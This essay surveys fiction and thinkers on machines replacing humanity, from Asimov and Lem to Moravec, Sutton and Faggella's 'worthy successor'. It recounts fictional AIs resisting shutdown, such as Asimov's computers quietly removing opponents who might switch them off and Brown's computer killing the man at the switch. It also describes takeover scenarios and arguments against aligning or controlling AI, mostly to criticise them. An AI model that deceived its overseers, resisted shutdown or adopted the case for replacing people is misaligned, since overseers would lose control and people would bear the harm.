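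Clarke told people not to mind being replaced, since they would have served a noble purpose, whereas Asimov suggested that they might deserve to be replaced. Asimov's argument is weaker in one respect, because it depends on guilt. A child born next year has done nothing to the planet, and if people are treating other species badly, the obvious remedy is to stop. Asimov also gave no reason to think that machines would treat those species any better.

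Asimov was gloomier about the years before machines replaced people. In 1964, the year Clarke gave his BBC interview at the New York World's Fair, Asimov forecast what a fair in 2014 would show. According to Scientific American, he expected that automation would have taken most jobs and that people would suffer badly from "the disease of boredom". Psychiatry would be the most important branch of medicine. The lucky few with creative work would be the elite, because only they would "do more than serve a machine". The New Republic's *Isaac Asimov's 2014 Predictions Missed the Internet* judges the forecast mostly wrong, and most working-age adults still had jobs in 2014. Clarke also feared boredom, but he expected sport, art and education to cure it.

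Science-fiction writers had already imagined what might happen to people whom machines looked after too well. In "The Machine" (1935), John W. Campbell, who later edited the magazine *Astounding*, described a planet with a machine built to be as helpful as possible. As Kurland recounts in *The computer in science fiction*, it takes over one job after another for some twenty-one thousand years. By the end its makers understand nothing, call it God, and sacrifice young women to make it work again. The machine leaves the planet so that they will have to learn to manage for themselves.

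In Campbell's story, people become obsolete through lack of practice, and the machine leaves as its last act of help. Campbell thought the shock would do them good. Clarke's machines also leave, but only because they have lost interest in us, and he imagined people would be rather sorry to be back in charge.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive with a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and take over every activity that might hurt anyone. Kurland mentions the sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), in which a man may not shave or cut up his own lamb chop. A survey of technology in fiction from Aberystwyth University notes that the humanoids are prepared to use permanent tranquillisers or lobotomy to keep people happy. By the end of the first story, the hero can only sit with his hands folded and pretend to be content.

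The humanoids are a serious problem for Clarke's view that people had nothing to fear from friendly machines. They bear no grudge, want nothing for themselves and do exactly what their inventor told them to. They also seem to be pursuing something people want, which is not to be hurt. Their mistake is to treat safety as the only thing worth having, which is close to Yudkowsky's later point about leaving one value out. The humanoids notice when people are miserable and respond by operating on them, which undercuts a possible defence of Clarke, that a truly intelligent machine would notice such misery.

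*The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), which the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published under the name Olof Johannesson, is the book closest in spirit to Clarke's. It is sympathetic to the machines, and its narrator is a computer writing history. The book describes a "symbiotic age" in which people and computers need each other, and one disaster in which society stops functioning. By the end, computers have learned to maintain computers.

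According to the Aberystwyth University survey, Alfvén's book treats human intelligence as a mere stepping stone to machine intelligence, and its narrator wonders "whether our society can afford mankind". Clarke had used the same image two years earlier and called being a stepping stone a privilege. Alfvén's satire is that a historian on the winning side would find the idea just as natural, and would then question the expense of keeping people.

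### Whether people could steer it

Asimov is best known for a proposal about control. He was bored by plots in which robots destroy their makers, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry on *I, Robot*, and wrote his first robot story at nineteen. His Three Laws of Robotics, which he set out in "Runaround" (1942) and which Kurland says Campbell helped him to draft, amount to this:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
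2. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

Asimov's laws of robotics work because of their order. A HAL that followed them, for example, could not have killed the sleeping astronauts, whatever its orders and however much it feared disconnection. In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin calls robots stronger, "more faithful, more useful" than people. Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov’s Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary* quotes Asimov's claim that he had convinced himself the laws were "necessary and sufficient for human safety".

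Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics might protect people from injury, but not from becoming obsolete, because a robot that obeys all three can still do everybody's job. Asimov considered obsolescence the greater worry. In a 1981 passage that the Aberystwyth University survey quotes, he wrote that people mainly feared losing their place to machines, not being injured. The First Law also leads to the problem Williamson described, because a robot that may not let anyone come to harm has a duty to take away people's razors.

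The stories in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, as Deseret News (2026) describes them, explore how machines that follow his Laws of Robotics might cope with the unpredictability of real life. In one of them, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers run the world economy under a statesman named Stephen Byerley. When small things start to go wrong, Byerley asks the robopsychologist Susan Calvin why. She works out that the computers are causing the problems on purpose. They have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole, and they are quietly removing their opponents from their jobs because those opponents might one day switch them off. People no longer decide their own future, and nobody can tell where the computers are leading them. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful.

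Twenty-five years later Asimov was less sure. In *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975), a small remnant of humanity lives comfortably under a giant computer until one man tricks it into wrecking itself. He tells the others that they are free, but they say nothing, and he asks whether this isn't what they wanted.

Lem described almost the same government by machine in 1964 and rejected it. Like Clarke, he thought a revolt of the machines was a myth, an electronic version of the medieval devil. But he still saw a danger. He imagined a Black Box that runs a country's economy and calculates that the population is growing too fast to maintain the standard of living. It recommends adding a harmless chemical to the water to make women less fertile. The people on its advisory board refuse.

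Later the Box finds that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and recommends the medicine. The medicine causes a mutation that lowers fertility only when combined with a second mutation, caused by a popular baldness remedy. The board tests the medicine on animals, which have not been given the remedy, and finds it safe. The Box is not hiding the effect, since it knows nothing about genes. It has only found a statistical connection that brings it closer to its goal.

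Unlike Asimov's computers, which know what they are doing and conceal it for our own good, Lem's Box conceals nothing, and neither it nor its supervisors understand what it is doing. Lem's version has proved closer to real life. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked people by the predicted cost of their treatment. Hospitals had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The program did not use race, and its designers had not meant to discriminate.

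A better machine, with an understanding of genes and medical history, might avoid these mistakes, so Lem also raised objections that would apply to a much better Box. If the machine has to keep an unstable system going, and its makers have forbidden it to change the causes of the instability, force may be its only means. People want to know how their whole society works, while the machine has reason to tell them only what they need for their own part in it. A society's goals also change, so a machine that served them perfectly at the start may not do so later. Lem concluded that handing government to a machine was possible but undesirable, and that society cannot give up "the burden of having to decide about its own fate". He had no objection to computers that studied society or solved particular problems.

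Clarke never answered the question of who should decide so directly. But it is less clear that people could follow Lem's advice. He thought the fear of being replaced made no sense because nobody intended to replace people throughout civilisation, although Bernal had come close to intending it in 1929. Lem's own example of a steelworks shows that people could be replaced without anyone intending it. The British management theorist Stafford Beer had proposed giving a steel company an automatic "brain" that would adjust everything to keep the company in business, under a board of directors. Lem pointed out that the brain would still make moral decisions, such as laying off workers, and that a brain which also considered the workers' interests would produce steel less efficiently.

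A country could therefore refuse to give power to a Black Box and still end up under many small ones, because each firm would lose money by refusing. Hendrycks makes a very similar argument about AI companies. Antikythera's *Existential Technologies* uses Lem's book to question the common belief that people control technology. Lem seems to have trusted societies to decide such things collectively, but his explanation of why they should is much better than his explanation of how.

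In Fredric Brown's "Answer", which Hipple reprints in full in less than a page, engineers join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one, and it declares itself God. People have lost control before the end of its first reply. When the man who threw the switch tries to turn it back, lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. People become obsolete in this story because someone put all the power in one place at one moment. In Clarke's retelling, the computer is more calculating and secures its power supply before it answers.

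The English writer Brian Aldiss was one of the few who doubted that machines would take over even if they got the chance. In "But Who Can Replace a Man?" (1958), which the Aberystwyth University survey also discusses, farm machines learn that people have died out and set off, quarrelling about rank, to run things for themselves. When they come across a starving man, he orders them to bring him food, and they obey at once.

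| Writer | Would machines surpass people? | Would that be good? | Could people steer it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarke, 1961–68 | Yes | Nothing to regret | He hardly asks |
| Campbell, "The Machine", 1935 | Yes | No, people forget how to live | No, the machine decides to leave |
| Asimov, robot stories, 1942–50 | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, through the Three Laws, until the machines reinterpret them |
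| Asimov, "Our Intelligent Servants" | Yes | Perhaps, since we may deserve it | Not discussed |
| Asimov, "Reflections on Personal Computers" | Not in the foreseeable future | Partnership would be better | Yes, computers are tools |
| Williamson, 1947 | Yes | No, safety crowds out everything else | No, not even the inventor can |
| Brown, 1954 | Yes, in an instant | Not for the man at the switch | No |
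| Aldiss, 1958 | No, they still want a master | Does not arise | Yes, by giving an order |
| Lem, 1964 | Yes | In science, but not in government | Yes, if society keeps the decisions |
| Alfvén, 1966 | Yes | The computer telling the story thinks so | No |

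## Later advocates of replacement by machines

Clarke, Asimov and Lem wrote about thinking machines from outside the field. From the 1980s on, the best-known people arguing that machines would or should replace humans were mostly roboticists and computer scientists, and some of them were trying to build such machines.

### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, who helped to set up the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, spent the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded on three tries in four, though it needed five hours to cover 90 feet, as he told Platt, in *Superhumanism*, a profile that Wired published in 1995. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that the descendants of such machines would succeed people:

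1. People inherit genes, but also a growing body of culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers.
2. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but machines do more of this work every year.
3. Sooner or later machines will maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and culture will no longer need human biology.
4. These machines will be our "artificial progeny", so what awaits us is not oblivion.

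Moravec called the third step a genetic takeover. The phrase comes from the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals, which were later replaced by organic molecules. Moravec thought DNA would soon be "out of a job" in the same way.

This improves on Clarke's comparison with the ape-men, which failed because computers carry none of our genes. Moravec could reply that genes are only one kind of inheritance, but a library holds our culture too, and nobody would call it our child. Step 3 covers only the machines' abilities, but whether they are our heirs depends on what they care about.

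Moravec offered a second route, in which people turn into machines. At school he had asked a classmate when a person would stop being human if someone replaced their neurons one by one with artificial parts that did the same job. In a later version, a robot surgeon removes a conscious patient's brain layer by layer while a computer takes over the work of each layer. A surgeon who could do this could presumably also copy the brain and leave it intact. There would then be two of the patient, and the original would still grow old. Moravec partly conceded this problem when he suggested that a person going to space might leave a copy on Earth, altered so that it preferred to stay.

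### What Moravec took from Clarke

In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec told Blair that when he was about ten, his mother let him choose three free books from a science-fiction book club. He picked the ones that looked thickest in the advertisement, and one was Clarke's *Childhood's End*. He reread them six or seven times and later found more Clarke, along with Asimov and Robert Heinlein, who "all had a wonderful effect". But he said that A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, with its giant thinking computer, affected him more than most. He didn't mention "The Obsolescence of Man".

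Clarke's fiction therefore influenced Moravec, though nothing in the interview links him to the essay. Moravec also influenced Clarke, whose notes to his novel *The Fountains of Paradise* (1979) cite Moravec's paper on a cable reaching down from orbit.

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the idea of a technological "Singularity", is a clearer case. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* calls Clarke a late friend of Kurzweil's and reports that Kurzweil still quotes *Profiles of the Future* in lectures and in print. But Kurzweil wants people to merge with machines and live on, while Clarke expected the human part of any merger to disappear.

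Killheffer (1999) reviewed Moravec, Kurzweil and a collection of Clarke's nonfiction together for the Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction. He found Clarke's 1962 argument nearly identical to Moravec's and Kurzweil's, and was puzzled that a writer with so much faith in people had made it. By 1995 Clarke had become more severe. In an essay that year, "The Coming Cyberclasm", he worried that people were turning into zombies plugged into their Walkmans, and wrote that the machines might unplug us and that it "would serve us right". This was Asimov's argument from guilt, which Clarke had not used in 1961.

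### A pension for the human race

Unlike Clarke, Moravec (1994) worked out who would pay for everyone's leisure. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he expected four generations of robots, each lasting about ten years and roughly matching a reptile, a mammal, a primate and a person. The last would arrive between 2030 and 2040. As robots took over factories and farms, people would be left selling services to one another, and wealth would concentrate among the owners. He expected voters to respond by taxing the robot companies and lowering the retirement age, eventually to birth.

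He also considered how humans could keep control of the machines. Companies with no human staff would have to win human customers in order to pay their taxes. People would write an elaborate version of Asimov's laws into the companies' software, and law-abiding companies would have to help suppress any that went wrong. Robots would have no vote. He had few qualms about this "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot to enjoy it. Anyone who wanted to become more than human would have to leave the Earth and give up their vote, pension and police protection, in return for enough money to settle in space.

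Moravec then told Platt how the arrangement would fail. Companies would move dangerous research into space, where taxes were low. If one went bankrupt on Earth and left its research station running, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The abandoned machines would rewrite themselves, compete, and turn the matter around them into computers, and eventually they would take over the Earth too. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, but expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

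All his safeguards therefore depend on no company ever losing control of a colony in space. He offered two consolations. The machines would take an interest in us as their ancestors, and they would have enough computing power to simulate our whole civilisation, with everyone in it. But the machines could be interested in us without caring about us, just as biologists are fascinated by the earliest microbes and still sterilise their instruments.

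When Platt asked about people who didn't want any of this, Moravec replied that the market would let them choose. They could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that seemed conscious and loved them, and he thought they would want each one. But someone who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to the end of humanity, and neighbours who refuse to buy one would share the same fate. In the same conversation, Moravec said that progress "is inflicted on people", as evolution is, which suggests they would have little choice.

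Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a review. Killheffer complained that Moravec and Kurzweil relied on the claim that this future was inevitable and never explained why anyone would choose it. He admitted that Moravec's reasoning half persuaded him, but he thought no species should accept extinction without resisting.

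Moravec's dates slipped as Clarke's did. In the 1970s he thought machines might match people by the mid-1980s, and around 1978 he put it about twenty years off. Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998) pointed out that he had said forty years in 1988 and was still saying forty years a decade later, and he replied "Patience". His hardware estimate has held up better. He thought a brain's work would take about 10<sup>13</sup> computations a second, and one graphics chip now does roughly a hundred times as many simple operations. But the general-purpose household robots he expected by 2010 were still uncommon in 2026.

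### Minsky and the brain that wears out

Marvin Minsky, the MIT professor whom Clarke had quoted in 1968, published his own version of the forecast in *Scientific American*. The title of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) and its term "mind-children" draw on the same ideas. Minsky credited Moravec but didn't mention Clarke.

Minsky's argument started with the limits of the human body and brain. Natural selection favours genes that help us to reproduce early, so it does little to keep old bodies in repair, and nobody lives much beyond 115. He cited experiments in which Thomas Landauer found that people never learned and remembered more than about two bits of information a second for any length of time. At that rate, twelve hours a day for a hundred years would add up to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky predicted that medicine would replace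 worn-out organs, and that engineers would connect new devices to the brain and eventually replace it as well.

At that point, Minsky wrote, we would have made ourselves into machines, and it would make no sense to talk about "us" and "them". Robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children." He saw it as people's job to make sure that the long struggle of evolution did not end in meaningless waste.

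Minsky mixed together two different events, people becoming machines and new machines replacing people. A woman who replaces her brain piece by piece may survive as a machine. Minsky insisted that she should, since simply swapping one brain for another would destroy the knowledge that made her who she was. But engineers could also build a new mind that was never a person and that thinks a million times faster than we do. Minsky called such minds our children too, although a person who dies does not survive because others have built one. He set no condition to prevent new minds from replacing people who could have become machines themselves, and he had "no patience" with the idea that machines might lack some vital ingredient such as consciousness.

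Minsky saw that others might not want what he wanted. In what he admitted were informal polls of several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to think that human lives were already too long, though his scientist friends could think of enough work to fill centuries. He found it worrying that so many people were resigned to dying, and wondered whether they might be dangerous because they had little to lose.

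### Schmidhuber's ants and Page's accusation

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber came closest to Clarke in tone. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter invented a kind of neural network with a long memory, which phones later used to recognise speech. He has also worked since about 1990 on artificial curiosity, in which a program rewards itself for learning something new.

In a 2017 interview with the Guardian, Schmidhuber predicted that machines would be more intelligent than people by about 2050. He said they would have little reason to stay in the biosphere and would go where the resources were, filling the galaxy within a couple of million years. He asked people to think of humanity as a small "stepping stone" on the universe's path towards greater complexity, and to be content with that. Clarke had used the same image on the BBC in 1964, but it is a common one, so the resemblance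 does not show that Clarke influenced Schmidhuber.

Schmidhuber does not fear the machines because he thinks beings mostly pay attention to others with similar goals. People, he points out, take little interest in ants and don't try to exterminate them. He also expects machines that need energy to look beyond the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. His figure is right, but the comparison with ants is not very comforting, because builders destroy ants' nests without any ill will. New machines would start on the Earth, among our power stations, and would need a good deal of material before they could leave.

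Larry Page, co-founder of Google, has not published a case for machine succession. His views are known through others, chiefly the physicist Max Tegmark, who described in *Life 3.0* (2017) an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party. By Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. When Musk objected, Page accused him of being a "speciesist", someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson reports that Musk said he was pro-human. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, while The New York Times dates it to 2015.

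Bernard Williams had defended the preference that Page objected to. Page's charge would have some force against someone who thought a conscious machine's pain didn't matter, but much less against someone who asks how Page knew that free machines would behave well. Page, who headed a company that bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, was repeating Clarke's optimism when he said "almost certainly".

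### Sutton and the age of design

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he quoted Moravec and said that people should not resist succession but "embrace and prepare for it". According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a panel in Toronto the same year that it might be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI systems autonomy one day.

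His fullest argument came in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can speak for all of humanity, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

From this he concluded that succession to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps.

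The first and fourth steps are open to doubt. People have sometimes held back from a technology without a world government. Biologists have cloned monkeys, for example, but nobody is known to have cloned a human being. The fourth step is true between species, since humans have power over chimpanzees. It is much less true among people, because the cleverest physicists don't rule countries. Intelligence brings power to someone who wants power and is free to pursue it. A very intelligent system without aims of its own would bring power to its owner rather than succeed humanity, though that could be just as alarming.

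People might regret succession even if it is inevitable, and Sutton gave two reasons not to. First, people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and AI would mean they had succeeded. Second, he said, the Earth is entering a fourth great stage in the history of the universe, after dust, stars and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but engineers will understand the minds they design and can therefore improve them.

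That description fits recent AI systems poorly, because engineers train them without knowing in detail how the result works. They are closer to Lem's black box than to a bridge. Williams's objection also applies, because there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank the stages of the universe.

Sutton said we could choose to see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship settles very little, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of Nazis because they were family. He added that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering. Sutton replied that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons anyway, and that humanity's record is poor. These points may make losing control easier to accept, but they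 give no reason to expect the machines to do better.

Patel suggested teaching machines honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents teach children. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but he added the condition that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", which he called very important. Clarke set no such condition. Sutton's condition is hard to reconcile with the four steps, in which the change will happen whatever people decide.

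In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton urged people to meet the next big step of the universe with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and to avoid centralised control based on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he sees a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas, by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. He also works on it at the company Keen Technologies.

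### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an American who runs an AI research and advisory business, is the clearest example of successionism as a programme. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Moravec had used the phrase in 1994, though there is no evidence that Faggella took it from him. In the podcast description for *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*, Faggella asks how we should "define and create" such a successor.

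Faggella's argument starts from what the philosopher Spinoza called *potentia*, a thing's power to persist and to act. In his account, life gained more of this power as it evolved from microbes to people, and it discovered new kinds of value, such as love and music. He thinks that most of what is valuable is still undiscovered and that human minds could never reach it, so it would be wrong to stop at humans. Shapiro, a former believer who now disagrees, sums up the conclusion in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) as a duty to create a superior species "and then step aside".

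But Faggella says the successor must be conscious, so that its achievements matter to someone, and must be able to keep developing new powers. At a symposium he held for about a hundred guests in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, he called the current race to build AI reckless, according to Wired.

His first condition addresses the objection that Clarke ignored, that a machine might be brilliant and feel nothing, but nobody yet knows how to test whether a machine meets it. His second does not require kindness. A powerful, conscious and endlessly inventive tyrant would meet both conditions, so only the phrase "morally valuable" could exclude it from his definition. If a growing range of powers makes a being valuable, the tyrant qualifies. Otherwise, Faggella needs to say what does make a being valuable, and people may already have it.

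### Clarke beside his successors

| | Forecast or programme | When | Test for the successor | Building it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarke | Forecast, with advice not to mind | Superior machines by 2001 or 2080; people may live on for centuries | None | No |
| Moravec | Forecast, and his life's work | Human level by about 2040 | Built-in laws on Earth, none in space | Yes |
| Minsky | Programme | No firm date | None, though people who convert should keep their identity | Yes |
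| Schmidhuber | Mostly forecast | By about 2050, then millions of years to fill the galaxy | None | Yes |
| Page, as others report him | Programme | No date | None | His company was |
| Sutton | Both | Even odds of human level by 2040 | None for the machine, but people should consent | Yes |
| Faggella | Programme | Not in a hurry | Conscious, and able to keep developing | No |

Clarke had nothing to gain if readers believed him. When a researcher working on thinking machines calls them inevitable, he is partly announcing his own plans, and he gives other researchers less reason to stop. The forecast may still be right, but the builders' confidence is not independent evidence for it.

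### How common the view is

The word "successionism" spread through the press in 2026. In Vox that year, Sigal Samuel described AI successionists as people who think AI is our rightful heir and might be our moral superior, and who therefore consider it wrong to keep the machines down or even to align them with human values. On this view, people should hand over the world even "if that means we go extinct." The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström also wrote about them. Torres (2026), a philosopher who has long criticised Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, objected in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label is too narrow, since many people in Silicon Valley reject it because they want the successors to be transformed versions of themselves, but would still have a new species replace ours.

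Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shows how hard these positions are to sort. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that people could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a successful way to merge with it. (A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) He has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

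Musk seems to have moved in the other direction. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that in October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a bootloader. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't quite say that, since machines could travel to the stars while people stayed at home, as Clarke expected.

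Other people in the industry seem resigned rather than eager. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was the only one he could see and was better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, she had found that this way of thinking was "not unusual". Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, uses the new word "handoverism" for the idea that people will or should gently give AI control of their future. People who expect this do not necessarily want humanity to die out. The future they expect is much like Clarke's museum, but they do not share his cheerfulness about it.

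Impressions from San Francisco parties are weak evidence of how many people favour replacement, and surveys of AI researchers don't measure it. In the largest, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a researcher who would welcome the outcome could give the same figure as one who dreaded it. Shapiro, who knows the successionists' circle, calls them a growing but still small chorus.

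Two surveys of American adults came closer to the subject, though neither asked directly whether machines should replace people. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked more than a thousand adults whether they would support a ban on developing sentient AI, and 69 per cent said they would. Such a ban would rule out the only kind of successor that Faggella would accept. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI and so has an interest in the result, surveyed 2,000 adults. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

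Opponents have begun to organise. In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. The companies without people that Moravec described could still own property there, because a corporation is a legal person whether people or machines make its decisions.

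### Freedom for machines, and the price of waiting

The most troubling argument for succession is that the machines might have experiences. Moravec's workforce, designed to enjoy its servitude, would then be a permanent class of slaves and might outnumber us many times over. Page and Sutton are right that planning for this would be ugly.

Machines' ability to copy themselves complicates the natural answer of freeing them without letting them govern, as people have done with former slaves. Minsky calculated that one machine that took a week to copy itself could become a billion within a year. After 33 weeks there would be more than eight billion, and if each had one vote, they would outvote all the people on Earth. Equal rights for machines could therefore also lead to machines succeeding humanity. The way to avoid this is to go slowly and not build minds that might be conscious until people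 have settled how to live with them.

Successionists who care about the whole future of the universe have a strong reason of their own to go slowly, which Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If a civilisation spreading through space could last for a billion years, starting a century late would lose it a ten-millionth of that time. If a century of research raised the chance of a good successor by even one percentage point, the gain would be a hundred thousand times the loss. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies out of reach, but Toby Ord estimates that a year's delay loses only about one part in five billion of what we could ever reach.

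Delay matters more to someone who wants to live for ever. About 60 million people die each year, and nearly everyone now alive would die during a delay of a century. That is a serious objection to delay for Minsky and Kurzweil, who hoped to become machines themselves, but it carries little weight for someone who thinks that humanity should step aside.

Delay also carries risks. A war or a collapse might come first and leave no successor of any kind, and a ban that nobody lifted would be a permanent loss by the successionists' standards. Careless builders might also go ahead while careful ones waited. The first step of Sutton's argument is that no organisation can stop everyone. If he is right, a long delay may be impossible, but it would still be the better choice, even for someone who shared his hopes for the machines.
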